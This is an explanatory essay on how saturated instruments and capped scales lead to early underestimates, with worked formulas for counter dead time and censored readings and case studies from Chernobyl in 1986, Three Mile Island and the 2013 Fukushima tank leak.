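# Instrument and scale saturation as a cause of early underestimation

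## What it means for a measurement to saturate

A measurement saturates when it hardly rises, or stops rising, although the quantity it measures still grows. Saturation does most harm at the start of an extreme event. The equipment nearest to hand is usually meant for ordinary conditions, so the first figures often come from instruments that reach the top of their scale early, and are too low. Examples are the 3.6 roentgens per hour that radiation meters showed at Chernobyl in 1986 (the roentgen is an older unit for the strength of a gamma or X-ray field) and the magnitude of 7.9 that Japan's weather agency first assigned to the Tohoku earthquake of 2011. Something similar happens more slowly with AI benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score and compare AI models. Once the best models score close to the maximum, further progress barely raises the score.

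An instrument's range runs from the lowest to the highest value it can measure. The top of the range is its ceiling, a term also used for the highest value that a scale or test can return. A reading at the ceiling is called an off-scale reading. It gives only a lower bound, meaning that the true value is at least as high as the reading.

A saturated reading gives only a lower bound, and the true value can be far higher. In September 1987, scrap collectors in the Brazilian city of Goiânia broke open an abandoned radiotherapy source. According to a 1988 report by the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, a medical physicist borrowed a meter from a uranium-prospecting office to check a suspicious package. The meter's range ended at 30 micrograys per hour (the gray is a unit of absorbed radiation dose), so the needle would stand in the same place at 31 as at any higher dose rate. When he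 switched it on, still some distance from the package, the needle went to full scale whichever way he pointed it. He thought the meter was defective and went back for another. A team later measured 0.4 sieverts per hour one metre from the remains of the source, which for gamma rays is roughly 400,000 micrograys per hour, or some 13,000 times the top of the meter's range.

### Where the ceiling sits

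A measurement passes through several stages before anyone reads it, and each stage can have its own ceiling. During the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania where a reactor core partly melted on March 28, 1979, the temperature printout reached its ceiling while the sensors were still producing a signal. The sensors were thermocouples in the core (junctions of two metals whose voltage rises with temperature), and they fed a computer that printed the temperatures. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Investigation into Information Flow During the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), the computer printed question marks once a temperature passed the range of its software calibration. Between 8 and 9 in the morning, technicians bypassed the computer and took readings at the terminals where the sensor wires came in. They got values from 80°F up to 2,620°F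 (about 1,440°C).

The highest of those values also exceeded the range of the calibration data. Snyder (1979) noted in *TMI Accident*, a memorandum to one of the NRC's commissioners, that no data linked voltage to temperature above 2,500°F for that type of thermocouple, so any higher temperature calculated from a voltage was an extrapolation.

A scale can also level off when the signal behind it is good. Some earthquake magnitude scales do this even though the seismometer records the shaking accurately, because they use only waves within a narrow band of periods, and those waves stop growing in step with the earthquake. Reporting classes can impose a ceiling too. Wikipedia's *Three Mile Island accident* lists the accident at Level 5 on the seven-level International Nuclear Event Scale. An accident ten times worse than one at Level 7 would also be rated 7, however good the measurements were.

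The location of the ceiling determines whether a better figure can be recovered afterwards. If the limit is in the display, the software or the reporting class, a better figure exists upstream and someone can retrieve it, as the technicians did. No such figure exists if the limit is in the sensor.

### Three shapes of saturation

The simplest shape is the hard stop, in which

reading = min(true value, ceiling).

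A saturating instrument is accurate up to a ceiling and gives the same reading for anything above it. For example, a gauge's needle can't move past its pin, and the best candidates on an exam all get the same score if they answer every question correctly, even if some are more able than others.

Radiation counters show the two other shapes, the levelling-off and the fold-back. A Geiger tube produces one pulse for each particle or ray it detects, then needs time to recover. The radiation knocks electrons loose from the gas in the tube, and these rush towards a central wire, freeing more electrons on the way and producing the pulse. The electrons arrive within microseconds, but the positive ions they leave behind drift off slowly. Until the ions have gone, they distort the electric field so much that another particle or ray produces a weak pulse or none. The dead time is the shortest interval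 at which the system can register two events separately. Patil (2010), in *Dead time and count loss determination for radiation detection systems*, puts it at hundreds of microseconds for a typical Geiger tube. Vernier, a maker of classroom instruments, cites a minimum of 90 microseconds for the tube in its monitors, which limits them to about 11,000 counts per second.

Call the true rate n, the dead time t and the reading m. What happens at high rates depends on what an arrival does when it falls within the dead time. In a "non-paralyzable" counter it does nothing. In each second the counter is then dead for mt seconds and live for the remaining 1 − mt, so it registers m = n(1 − mt), which rearranges to

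m = n/(1 + nt).

As n grows, m creeps towards 1/t without getting there. This is the levelling-off.

In a "paralyzable" counter each arrival during the dead time starts the dead time again. The counter can register an event only after a silence of at least t. *Multiple hits in wire chambers and other particle detectors* works out the chance of such a silence: for events that arrive at random it is exp(−nt), and *Multiple hits in wire chambers and other particle detectors* (2007) therefore gives

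m = n·exp(−nt).

This reading climbs to a peak at n = 1/t and then falls towards zero as the radiation gets stronger. That is the fold-back.

With a dead time of 100 microseconds and a true rate of 50,000 per second, nt = 5. The non-paralyzable counter reads 50,000/6, or about 8,300 per second, and the paralyzable one reads 50,000 × 0.0067, or about 340. The table compares both with a display that cannot read above 8,000.

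| True rate (per second) | Hard stop at 8,000 | Levelling-off, n/(1 + nt) | Fold-back, n·exp(−nt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 909 | 905 |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 5,000 | 3,679 |
| 50,000 | 8,000 | 8,333 | 337 |
| 1,000,000 | 8,000 | 9,901 | 0 |

The two counters behave almost identically at low rates, so you can't tell which kind you have from a routine check with a weak source.

In principle an operator can undo the levelling-off by calculating the true rate n = m/(1 − mt), where m is the measured rate and t is the dead time. But the correction is least accurate at high rates, where it is most needed. By the formula in *Phenomenology of Rate-Related Nonlinear Effects in Nuclear Spectroscopy* (2014), a small error in the dead time produces an error n² times as large in the corrected rate. At a true rate of 50,000 per second, an error of one microsecond in the dead time changes the corrected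 rate by 2,500 per second, a tolerable 5 percent. At a true rate of a million per second, the same error changes it by as much as the rate itself.

The fold-back is more dangerous because a reading of 337 looks ordinary. A true rate of about 350 per second would also produce it, so an operator can't tell from the reading alone whether the source is weak or more than a hundred times stronger.

Patil reports that the mathematician William Feller, who proposed the idealized models, placed real counters somewhere between them. Patil and Usman (2009), in *Measurement and Application of Paralysis Factor for Improved Detector Dead-Time Characterization*, put Geiger counters at about 5 percent on a scale from 0 (non-paralyzable) to 100 percent (fully paralyzable). Under their combined formula, the counter in the example would read about 6,800 at a true rate of 50,000 per second, much closer to the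 non-paralyzable model's prediction than to the paralyzable model's. At a million per second it would read about 70, because the reading still folds back, though at a higher true rate than in the fully paralyzable model.

Dead time is only one cause of this. Ludlum Measurements, a Texas manufacturer of radiation meters, describes detectors whose pulses shrink in a strong field until they fall below the threshold at which the meter counts them. The count rate drops as the field gets stronger, and eventually the instrument appears to have stopped working.

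### Off-scale readings as censored observations

Statisticians call an observation censored when they know only that the true value lies beyond some limit. An off-scale reading is censored in this sense. If a meter's maximum is 10, a reading of 10 shows only that the true value is at least 10, whereas the same reading in the middle of another meter's range shows that the true value is close to 10.

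Statisticians usually estimate an unknown quantity from the likelihood, the probability of the observed data under each candidate value of that quantity. An exact reading x contributes f(x), the probability density at x. An off-scale reading at a ceiling c contributes 1 − F(c), the probability that the true value exceeds c, where F(c) is the probability that it is at or below c. Using f(c) instead would treat the true value as equal to the ceiling, when the reading only shows that it is above the ceiling.

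Suppose a surveyor measures the dose rate at five places where the true values, in some unit, are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30. The true mean is 10. The surveyor's meter can't read above 10, so the recorded values are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and their average is 6. Leaving out the off-scale reading as unreliable lowers the average further, to 5. If the highest true value had been 300 instead of 30, the true mean would have been 64, but the recorded values and their average would have been the same.

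If we assume, for illustration, that dose rates follow an exponential distribution with mean μ, then f(x) = exp(−x/μ)/μ and 1 − F(10) = exp(−10/μ). With all five readings taken as exact, the likelihood is exp(−30/μ)/μ⁵, which is greatest at μ = 30/5 = 6, the plain average again. Treating the fifth reading as censored replaces f(10) with 1 − F(10), which removes one factor of 1/μ. The likelihood becomes exp(−30/μ)/μ⁴, and the best estimate rises to 30/4 = 7.5.

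This is a limited improvement. The estimate is still short of 10, and it would also be 7.5 if the hottest place had been at 300, because the calculation relies entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution above the ceiling. If all five readings are off-scale, the likelihood is exp(−50/μ), which keeps rising as μ grows, so there is no best estimate. Someone with a single meter whose needle is against its pin has the same problem. They have only a lower bound, and a reason to find a meter with a wider range.

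### Other causes of a low reading, and signs of overload

An instrument can read too low because it has been destroyed rather than saturated. A saturated instrument is generally intact and will read correctly again once the quantity falls back within its range, whereas a destroyed one will not. The output of a destroyed instrument also sets no bound on the quantity being measured. A thermocouple that has burned through, for example, tends to give no reading, or a very low and erratic one.

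A sensor in the wrong place is a different problem from a saturated one, because its reading may be correct for the spot where it sits. One radiation monitor at Three Mile Island was high in the reactor building, behind lead shielding. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) reports that the shielding was meant to cut the radiation reaching the monitor by a factor of 100. When the monitor read 8 rems per hour (the rem is an older unit of radiation dose), the control room staff estimated the level in the building at about 800. They could make this correction because they knew about the lead, and a meter with a wider range would not have helped them.

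A sensor can also read low because it responds too slowly. That afternoon hydrogen burned inside the same building, and all 16 thermometers there peaked below 200°F. The pressure record implies an average air temperature of about 1,200°F, according to *Data Integrity Review of Three Mile Island Unit 2 Hydrogen Burn Data*. The most likely explanation is that the thermometers had little time to warm up, because the pressure spike passed within seconds.

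Designers can make saturation easier to recognize by having the instrument signal an overload instead of staying at its top value. This requires a second quantity that keeps rising after the main one stops. Ludlum Measurements uses the steady electric current through the detector, which increases as the pulses shrink. Once the current passes a set level, a circuit drives the needle to full scale or lights a lamp. For Geiger tubes, the company recommends setting this level between the meter's full-scale reading and the point where the meter no longer responds to a stronger field.

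Driving the needle to full scale makes the reading stop at its maximum instead of folding back to a lower value. This is much safer, but the user still sees a pinned needle, which the physicist in Goiânia took for a defect. A separate signal is better. One electronic dosimeter replaces its digits with a row of letters when the dose rate exceeds its range, and records the event.

A signal that a reading is out of range should have no other meaning. At Three Mile Island, the computer printed question marks both for a temperature beyond its range and for a faulty sensor or input. At 4:10 in the afternoon, a supervisor told the NRC that the core temperatures were unavailable and that the computers were printing question marks, which he explained as a malfunction. He did not mention that the temperatures might be out of range. Technicians had measured 2,620°F at the terminals about seven hours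 earlier.

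## Chernobyl, 1986: radiation meters that stopped at 3.6 roentgens per hour

At about 1:24 a.m. on April 26, 1986, the fourth reactor of the Chernobyl nuclear plant, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during an electrical test. The explosion destroyed the roof of the reactor hall and scattered fuel and graphite from the core around the building. For hours afterwards, the plant's managers relied on a radiation figure of about 3.6 roentgens per hour (R/h), which was the highest level that the radiation technicians' meters could show.

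Much of what is known about the reading comes from three accounts that are not equally reliable. Medvedev, a nuclear engineer who had once worked at the plant, returned there immediately after the accident. His *Chernobyl Notebook* (1989) combines survivors' testimony with scenes whose dialogue and private thoughts he must have reconstructed. *First days of the Chernobyl accident. Private experience* is a first-hand account by Karpan, a physicist in the plant's nuclear safety department who arrived that morning and took measurements. Imanaka (2013), in *Historical review of nuclear disasters during the process of nuclear development program*, published a record of the 1987 trial of the plant's managers. Karpan had pieced this record together from his own courtroom notes and other people's because the official transcript was not public, so it is more reliable for the substance of the testimony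 than for exact words or units.

### The meters at hand

Nikolay Gorbachenko was the dosimetrist on duty, the technician responsible for measuring radiation. He sat at a panel that displayed the readings of fixed detectors in Units 3 and 4. In testimony printed by Medvedev, he recalled that the Unit 4 part of the panel went dead after the explosion and that all the instruments for Unit 3 went off scale. He also had a portable meter with a ceiling of 1,000 microroentgens (millionths of a roentgen) per second, and it went off scale too. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so in the more usual unit the ceiling was

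1,000 µR/s × 3,600 s/h = 3,600,000 µR/h = 3.6 R/h.

Gorbachenko had another instrument with a scale up to 1,000 roentgens, but it burned out when he switched it on. He did not say why. He was left with the small meter. Another wide-range meter was in a locker, but rubble blocked the way to it, and Krasnozhon, the deputy head of radiation safety, had the key and had not yet arrived.

The plant had better meters elsewhere on the site. According to Imanaka, its director, Viktor Bryukhanov, testified that the safety department, the laboratory for radiation outside the plant and the civil defence headquarters all kept instruments. Later that morning Karpan borrowed a military meter, a DP-5, from the head of civil defence. The 3.6 R/h ceiling was therefore a limit of the meters the night shift had within reach, and someone could have ended the shortage by bringing a meter from another part of the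 site.

### From "off scale" to "not much"

Gorbachenko went to the Unit 4 control room and told the shift chief, Aleksandr Akimov, that his meter was off scale everywhere. He estimated the radiation at "probably about 4 roentgens per hour" and said that at that level people could work for about five hours. In another scene in Medvedev's account, he suggests assuming 5 roentgens per hour and says it could be more.

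The five hours came from a dose limit. Krasnozhon, who later took over at the panel, also told anyone who asked that they could work for five hours. He assumed an allowance of 25 rems, and one roentgen of gamma rays gives a dose of roughly one rem, so a worker at 5 R/h would reach the limit in five hours. At exactly 3.6 R/h it would take almost seven, so the rule allowed a margin of about 40 percent above the meter's ceiling. But the reading was only a lower bound, and that margin could not protect workers from a field a hundred times stronger.

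The guess was about right for the control room, where Medvedev puts the level at 3 to 5 R/h an hour after the explosion. But the meters gave the same reading everywhere else. Gorbachenko's assistant Pshenichnikov took one outside and up to the roof, where firemen were falling ill, and it showed about 4 R/h. Medvedev gives the roof's true level as 2,000 to 15,000 R/h. Because a saturated meter hides both the true level in a place and the differences between places, the dosimetrists could not tell their colleagues which rooms to avoid or which route was safest.

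According to Medvedev, Bryukhanov came into the control room at 2:30 and asked about the radiation. Akimov replied that Gorbachenko's meter was showing 1,000 microroentgens per second, but didn't mention that the needle was off scale. "Well, that is not much," said Bryukhanov, and asked whether he could tell Moscow that the reactor was intact. The wording is doubtful, because Akimov died of radiation sickness within weeks and Bryukhanov gave a different account in court. He testified that he had seen the damage as he drove past Unit 4, had expected the worst and had reported to his superiors that the unit was in ruins.

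The trial record is firmer on how the number was reported afterwards. According to Imanaka, Bryukhanov signed a message to the party authorities at about 11 in the morning that gave 1,000 microroentgens for the plant site and 2 to 4 for the neighbouring town of Pripyat. The record has "per hour" after both figures, which must be a slip for "per second", because 2 to 4 microroentgens per hour is below the natural background almost anywhere. The indictment likewise accused him of reporting 3 to 6 R/h. The chief engineer, Nikolay Fomin, testified that the managers had kept staff working in the turbine hall because Krasnozhon had reported that levels there did not exceed 1,000 microroentgens.

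The meter had shown only that the field was at least 3.6 R/h. Gorbachenko turned this into "about 4", Akimov passed it on as a measured value, and Fomin understood it as a maximum. The saturated meter could not justify any of these steps. According to Medvedev, the calls to Moscow described the radiation as within normal limits.

### The fields above the ceiling

Five hours at 3.6 R/h would have given a dose of 18 roentgens, below the allowance of 25. The actual dose over five hours depended on the place, and the sources disagree about how strong the radiation was. The table uses 500 roentgens as a lethal dose, the figure implied by Medvedev's remark that 2,500 rads was enough to kill a man five times. (For gamma rays, the rad, a unit of absorbed dose, is close to the roentgen.) The time to a lethal dose, in hours, is 500 divided by the radiation level in R/h. At 10,000 R/h, that is 0.05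 hours, or three minutes.

| Field (R/h) | Place and source | Dose in five hours (R) | Time to 500 R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | Ceiling of Gorbachenko's meter | 18 | 139 hours |
| 50 | 35–40 metres from the reactor, in the morning (Karpan) | 250 | 10 hours |
| 200 | Close to turbine 8, highest reading (Karpan) | 1,000 | 2.5 hours |
| 500–15,000 | Turbine hall, ground level (Medvedev) | 2,500–75,000 | 1 hour to 2 minutes |
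| 10,000 or more | Rubble of the pump room (Medvedev) | 50,000 or more | 3 minutes or less |
| 30,000 | Beside the open reactor (Medvedev) | 150,000 | 1 minute |

The two witnesses' figures for the turbine hall alone differ by a factor of up to 75. Medvedev also describes glowing blocks of graphite and pieces of fuel on the floor, whereas Karpan walked as far as turbine 8 and found only soot, junk and fragments of floor slabs.

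The doses people received offer a rough check. Medvedev writes that several men worked in and around the turbine hall until about 5:00, roughly three and a half hours after the explosion. Four of them survived doses of about 350 roentgens each, which implies an average field of roughly 100 R/h. Four others died after receiving 1,000 rads or more, which implies an average of at least 280 R/h. Fields of thousands of roentgens per hour can't have been present throughout the hall, or all eight would have received a fatal dose within minutes. The same applies outdoors. Medvedev has the deputy chief engineer, Anatoly Dyatlov, and a dosimetrist walking over ground at about 15,000 R/h, yet gives them a total of 400 rads. They would have received that dose in 96 seconds at 15,000 R/h, and their tour of the building must have taken longer.

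Medvedev's high figures are therefore best read as values close to pieces of fuel or graphite, and Karpan's as more typical of the surrounding space. Karpan's figures may be somewhat too low for the night of the accident, because radiation from fresh debris weakens as the shortest-lived products decay. His highest reading beside turbine 8 may also be a lower bound, because the scale of a standard DP-5 ends at 200 R/h. He does report isolated spots on the site at 1,000 R/h and higher.

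A third figure comes from an interview in the volume Imanaka edited. Anatoliy Mazur, a turbine installer, was 200 to 300 metres from Unit 4 for about two hours that morning and later heard that the level there had been about 80 R/h. Imanaka, who took part in the interview, suspected it had been higher.

The five-hour rule was unsafe even if the low estimates are correct. A worker received the allowed 25 rems in half an hour at 50 R/h, and in seven and a half minutes at 200 R/h.

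### Vorobyov's meter

During the night, Serafim Vorobyov, the head of the plant's civil defence staff, brought a meter with a higher range. Medvedev calls him Solovyev and notes that he has altered the name (the trial record also mentions a different man called Solovyov). In Medvedev's account, the meter could measure up to 250 roentgens, about 70 times the ceiling of Gorbachenko's. Vorobyov walked past the turbine hall to the rubble, and in several places this meter went off scale as well.

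The reading of 250 R/h was also only a lower bound, but it was far more informative. A burst pipe or a damaged tank could explain a field of at least 3.6 R/h, but at least 250 R/h across parts of the site is much harder to explain without a badly damaged reactor. Vorobyov reported the reading to Bryukhanov. According to Medvedev, Bryukhanov told him that there could be no such fields, that his instrument was broken, and that he could throw it on the dust heap. Vorobyov insisted that the instrument was correct.

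The suspicion was not absurd. The physicist in Goiânia also took a pinned needle for a defect, but he went back for a second meter. In Medvedev's scene nobody does so, and the director accepts or rejects the measurement based on what he believes about the reactor. A meter with a higher range can't help if any reading high enough to contradict that belief is taken as proof that the meter is faulty.

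Bryukhanov gave the court another version, in which he had believed the readings. According to Imanaka's record, he testified that Vorobyov had reported 30 to 35 and 40 to 50 R/h, and that he himself had driven to the west and north sides of the plant and measured up to 200 R/h. A court expert objected that Vorobyov and Solovyov denied having been with him at the spot he had named earlier. Bryukhanov replied that it might have been someone else. When the prosecutor asked why the message to the party authorities had left out the 200 R/h, he answered that he had not reread the text carefully and that the figure should have been included.

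He was also asked why he had forbidden the two men to pass on their data. He said that all sorts of people were telephoning the higher authorities and that he had not wanted the information to spread to outsiders. He had told the men to keep in touch with the civil defence headquarters and call nobody else. The prosecutor pointed out that both men had described him as unwilling to listen.

The hour of Vorobyov's report is uncertain. According to the indictment, Bryukhanov learned of the 200 R/h at about 3:00, and he did not object when the judge asked him about this. Karpan, however, quotes Vorobyov as saying that the telephone operator called him out at 4:58. The later time looks like a mistake, because Vorobyov remembered giving a lift to the plant's party secretary, and Bryukhanov places the secretary in his office soon after he himself arrived at around 2:00. Either way, Bryukhanov had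 the higher figures for at least five hours before he signed the message.

Medvedev describes disbelief, while the testimony suggests concealment, or at least a wish to control who knew. The evidence does not settle which is right, and both may be true of different moments that night. The difference matters little for the question of saturation, because in both accounts the director had heard a figure at least eight times the meter's ceiling, and probably more than fifty times, while the official figure stayed at 3.6 R/h.

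The court sentenced him to ten years in a labour camp, with a concurrent five years for abusing his official powers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Director, 2 Aides Get 10 Years in Labor Camp*. On the opening day he had denied the safety violations but admitted the abuse of power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *6 Go on Trial in Chernobyl Disaster*. The verdict adds little to the testimony. The trial took three weeks, and Shin-ichiro Hirano, who translated the record for Imanaka, had the impression that its main purpose was to punish those responsible quickly and close the matter.

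### Evidence that needed no meter

The meters' upper limit explains much of what happened in the first hour or so. Gorbachenko had no usable instrument that could distinguish 4 R/h from 4,000, and people went into ruined rooms to search for colleagues without knowing how high the radiation was. Some of them would have gone anyway. The turbine crew had to put out fires and remove hydrogen from a generator to prevent another explosion, and a true reading might have shortened their turns at that work but would hardly have made them abandon it.

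The meters' ceiling also made it easier to believe that the reactor had survived. Dyatlov believed that hydrogen had exploded in an emergency water tank and blown off the roof, and a reading of 3.6 R/h did not contradict this. His theory led to the order to keep pumping water into the reactor. Akimov and an operator, Leonid Toptunov, climbed into the wreckage to open water valves by hand, in a room that Medvedev puts at about 5,000 R/h. Both men died. The pipes to the core had already broken, so the water ran into the lower levels of the building and carried radioactive debris with it.

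But there was stronger evidence against the theory than any dose rate. The graphite blocks came from inside the reactor core, so finding one on the asphalt meant that the core had broken open. In Medvedev's account, Dyatlov walked among these blocks in the dark without realizing what they were. Two trainees looked into the burning reactor from the ruined hall and reported that the hall was gone, but Dyatlov told them they had misunderstood what they saw. Valeriy Perevozchenko, the reactor shift foreman, told Akimov that the reactor was destroyed. Akimov replied that Perevozchenko was confused and should go to the medical station. At 10:00 Anatoliy Sitnikov, an experienced physicist whom Fomin had sent to look from a neighbouring roof, also told Fomin and Bryukhanov that the reactor was destroyed, but the pumping continued.

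Some of this may be exaggerated. Fomin testified that Sitnikov had spoken only of partial destruction, though Fomin had an obvious interest in saying so. Karpan portrays Akimov more favourably and reports that he told another shift supervisor at 3:40 that this was a "general radiological accident", the most serious category. This does not quite contradict Medvedev, since Akimov could have recognized a grave release of radiation and still hoped that the reactor vessel was holding. But it suggests that at least one man in the control room no longer considered the radiation "not much" well before the official message went out.

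Laboratory analysis gave a further check that did not depend on the range of a portable meter, because a laboratory can take a sample small enough for its instruments to measure, however strong the field it came from. Karpan reports that by about noon his colleague Vitaliy Perminov had analysed dust and water from the site. Every dust sample contained particles of nuclear fuel, and neptunium, an element that forms in reactor fuel, accounted for 17 percent of the activity. Karpan took this as proof that the core had been destroyed, and says that the managers received the result. He had also calculated that air cooling was now enough and advised them to stop pumping water. He puts the amount pumped that day at 10,000 cubic metres.

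If Gorbachenko had had a wider-range meter at 1:30, it might have saved lives, especially among the people who relied on the five-hour rule. Whether it would have changed what the managers reported is much less clear. Within about ten hours they received a better reading, several eyewitness reports and a laboratory analysis, and none of these stopped the pumping or changed the message that Bryukhanov signed. Karpan also complains that only the director and the chief engineer had access to what senior staff found in the damaged unit. That would help explain why Krasnozhon was still giving people the five-hour limit after Vorobyov had gone around the site.

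### Pripyat, where the readings were in range

The town of Pripyat, home to about 50,000 people, including most of the plant's workers, provides the clearest test of the saturation explanation. Technicians from the plant measured radiation there from about 3:00 a.m. on April 26, and levels that day were far below the maximum that even the small meters could read.

Karpan cites a report, signed by Bryukhanov and the head of the laboratory that took these measurements, which gave 4 to 15 microroentgens per second for the town, or about 14 to 54 milliroentgens (thousandths of a roentgen) per hour. By Karpan's account, the rules required the authorities to inform the public above 0.05 milliroentgens per hour, so the reported levels were roughly 290 to 1,080 times the threshold. Even the lower figures in the message from the trial, 2 to 4 microroentgens per second, were about 144 to 288 times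 the threshold. As Karpan argues, the director's own figures were enough to show that a warning was due, even to someone who did not know about the hundreds of roentgens per hour at the reactor.

The rules also required sirens, at 200 milliroentgens per hour. (The English text of Karpan's account prints "roentgens" here, evidently by mistake.) The laboratory's workbook shows when the town crossed that line:

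| Time | Range across the measuring points (milliroentgens per hour) |
|---|---|
| April 26, 10:00 | 7–72 |
| April 26, 22:00 | 29–360 |
| April 27, 07:00 | 100–550 |
| April 27, 14:00 | 290–1,080 |

Gorbachenko's meter could read up to 3,600 milliroentgens per hour, more than three times the highest value in this table. Karpan mentions isolated spots in the town where radiation reached 50 roentgens per hour, but the rule on informing the public did not depend on finding them.

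No warning came that day. After hearing about the fuel particles, Karpan telephoned his wife and told her to shut the windows and pack a bag for the children. At about 2:00 in the afternoon he tried to drive the family out of town. An armed policeman turned the car back, and Karpan got through only because a police captain he knew came along. On his way back to the plant he met groups of children who wanted to see the destroyed reactor. The evacuation began at 2:00 the following afternoon. According to Time's *Disasters Judgment at Chernobyl*, one of the charges at the trial was that the defendants had failed to notify people living near the plant until 36 hours after the accident.

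Bryukhanov argued that he had no authority to warn or evacuate the town, which he thought was the responsibility of its executive committee. When Sitnikov's widow asked him in court whether he had told the committee to have people close their windows, he said he did not remember. He has a point about the chain of command. Karpan quotes Vorobyov as explaining that local officials were unsure of their own judgement and waited for more senior ones to decide. The head of civil defence for Ukraine and the deputy head for the whole Soviet Union soon arrived in Pripyat, and Vorobyov expected them to act. They issued no warning either, and Vorobyov said he still did not know why.

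Officials kept giving low radiation figures after any shortage of instruments had ended. According to Karpan, senior Soviet officials told a press conference in Moscow on May 6, ten days after the explosion, that the level in the area of Unit 4 was about 15 milliroentgens per hour. He puts the actual level around the plant at 5 to 300 R/h. Meter saturation can't explain the official figure, which is 240 times lower than the 3.6 R/h limit of Gorbachenko's meter.

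## Fukushima, 2013: a water tank leak read at the meter's limit

In March 2011 a tsunami crippled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and fuel melted in three of its reactors. By the summer of 2013 the operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), was storing radioactive water there in about 1,000 tanks, 305 of them made of bolted steel plates. On August 19 a worker on patrol found that one of the bolted tanks, in an area called H4, had leaked. TEPCO estimated the loss at about 300 tonnes. It then checked its other tanks, measuring radiation in millisieverts per hour (mSv/h), a dose rate weighted for biological harm. At one tank it first reported 100 mSv/h, the highest level the meter could read, but within two weeks the reported figure rose to 1,800 and then 2,200 mSv/h.

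### A ceiling reported as a value

TEPCO's staff had reached this limit on the day they found the leak. At the worst spot beside the leaking tank, they measured 1.5 mSv/h of gamma rays and ">98.5" mSv/h of beta rays, the fast electrons that some radioactive substances emit. These figures appear in a table in *Evaluation of the report of Tokyo Electric Power Company regarding the leakage* (2015), by Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority. They add up to exactly 100, so the total reading had evidently stopped at the top of the scale, and someone had subtracted the gamma figure to get the beta figure. The "greater than" sign correctly marks the beta figure as a lower bound.

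On August 22 TEPCO inspected all its bolted tanks and found two hot spots in another area, H3. Its summary of the inspection, *福島第一原子力発電所構内におけるボルト締めタンクの総点検結果について* (2013), gives 70 mSv/h beside tank 10 of one group and 100 mSv/h beside tank 4 of another. The 100 was the meter's upper limit, but the summary gives it with no "greater than" sign and no mention of the limit. Because the inspectors were to record one significant figure, it looked like an ordinary rounded result. The same thing had happened at Chernobyl, where "off scale" became "about 4 roentgens per hour". Both spots at H3 were dry, and the water in both tanks stood as high as when TEPCO had filled them.

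On August 31 a patrol measured about 1,800 mSv/h at the same place beside tank 4, and about 220 beside tank 10. TEPCO's *Water Leak at a Tank in the H4 area in Fukushima Daiichi* (2013), one of a series of bulletins, compared these figures with "approx. 100" and 70 from August 22 and promised an investigation of the difference. The same bulletin described a patrol reading under a dripping pipe as "not less than 100mSv/h", before a further measurement there gave 230. TEPCO evidently knew how to report an off-scale reading, but did not do so for tank 4.

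The next day, a spokesman said the earlier instruments could measure only up to 100 millisieverts and the new ones up to 10,000, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Fukushima radiation levels surge 18-fold*.

### The 18-fold rise

News outlets had already reported the comparison by then. The Christian Science Monitor's article and the South China Morning Post's *Fukushima workers struggle to contain toxic water at nuclear plant* both opened by saying that radiation near the tank had "spiked 18-fold". DW's *Radiation spike at Fukushima* (2013) described readings that "have increased 18-fold". All three mentioned the change of instrument, though the Monitor did so only in its tenth paragraph. Reuters' headline, *Fukushima radiation levels 18 times higher than previously thought* (2013), was more careful because it described a change in what people believed about the radiation, but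 the article also began with the 18-fold spike.

The factor of 18 is 1,800 divided by 100. Let x be the true level on August 22. The rise was then

1,800 / x, with x ≥ 100,

which is at most 18. Dividing by a lower bound gives an upper bound, so the reports had presented the largest rise compatible with the two readings as the rise that took place. If x was 1,800, nothing had changed. If x was 5,000, the radiation had fallen by almost two-thirds.

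The spokesman said that the higher reading was "partly" due to the new instrument, which implies that some of the rise was real. That can't be confirmed from the two readings at tank 4. Tank 10 is a better test, because its first reading of 70 mSv/h was within the old meter's range. The level there appeared to triple, but it did not stay at the higher level. The table gives TEPCO's close-range readings, in mSv/h.

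| Place | August 22 | August 31 | September 1 | September 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank 4, south side | 100 (ceiling) | 1,800 | 1,100 | 400 |
| Tank 4, north side | – | – | 1,700 | 2,200 |
| Tank 10 | 70 | 220 | 80 | 70 |

On the south side of tank 4, the reading fell by more than three-quarters in three days, with no change of scale to explain it. (Another TEPCO document gives 500 for September 3 instead of 400.) Radioactive decay can't explain the drop if the source was mainly strontium-90, the chief beta emitter identified in the leaked H4 water, because its half-life is about 29 years. The position of the meter is a likelier cause. Radiation from a small source weakens with the square of the distance, so holding a meter at 7.5 centimetres instead of 5 would cut the reading by more than half. For the same reason, the tripling at tank 10 is weak evidence of a real rise.

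Reuters' *Fukushima radiation readings hit new high near contaminated tanks* (2013) made another misleading comparison when it reported that readings near the tanks had "spiked more than 20 percent to their highest level". It compared 2,200 with the previous high of 1,800, but TEPCO had measured the 2,200 on the north side of the tank and the 1,800 on the south side, where the level was now 400. The north side reading had risen 29 percent, from 1,700, which is well within the scatter of the other repeat readings. Inspectors were also checking more places with each patrol, and adding places can only raise the record high or leave it unchanged.

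### How a new instrument creates a trend

Suppose the true level beside a tank falls over four inspections from 6,000 to 4,000, 2,500 and 1,800 mSv/h. For the first three, the inspectors use a meter that stops at 100, and for the last they use one that reaches 10,000. Their record is

100, 100, 100, 1,800.

The record shows a steady level and then a sudden jump, although the radiation was falling the whole time. The jump appears because switching to a wider range reveals the whole difference between the old meter's limit and the true level at once. The same fault can arise in any long series of measurements, including the scores of AI models when evaluators replace one suite of tasks with a harder one.

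People also tend to switch to a better instrument when the old one has gone off scale or when they suspect something is wrong. False jumps are therefore most likely during an emergency, when the public is already inclined to believe things are getting worse.

The simplest safeguard is to use both instruments at the same place on the same day. If the patrol had held the old meter beside tank 4 on August 31, it would presumably have shown 100 again, and the reason for the jump would have been obvious. By September 3 TEPCO was measuring the known hot spots with a high-range device as well as taking its normal patrol readings.

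When the old meter is no longer available, an analyst can cap the new readings at the old ceiling. For tank 4 this gives 100 on August 22 and min(1,800, 100) = 100 on August 31, so the capped readings give no evidence of a change. The method discards a lot of information, since here it could have revealed only a fall below 100, but it does not create a false rise.

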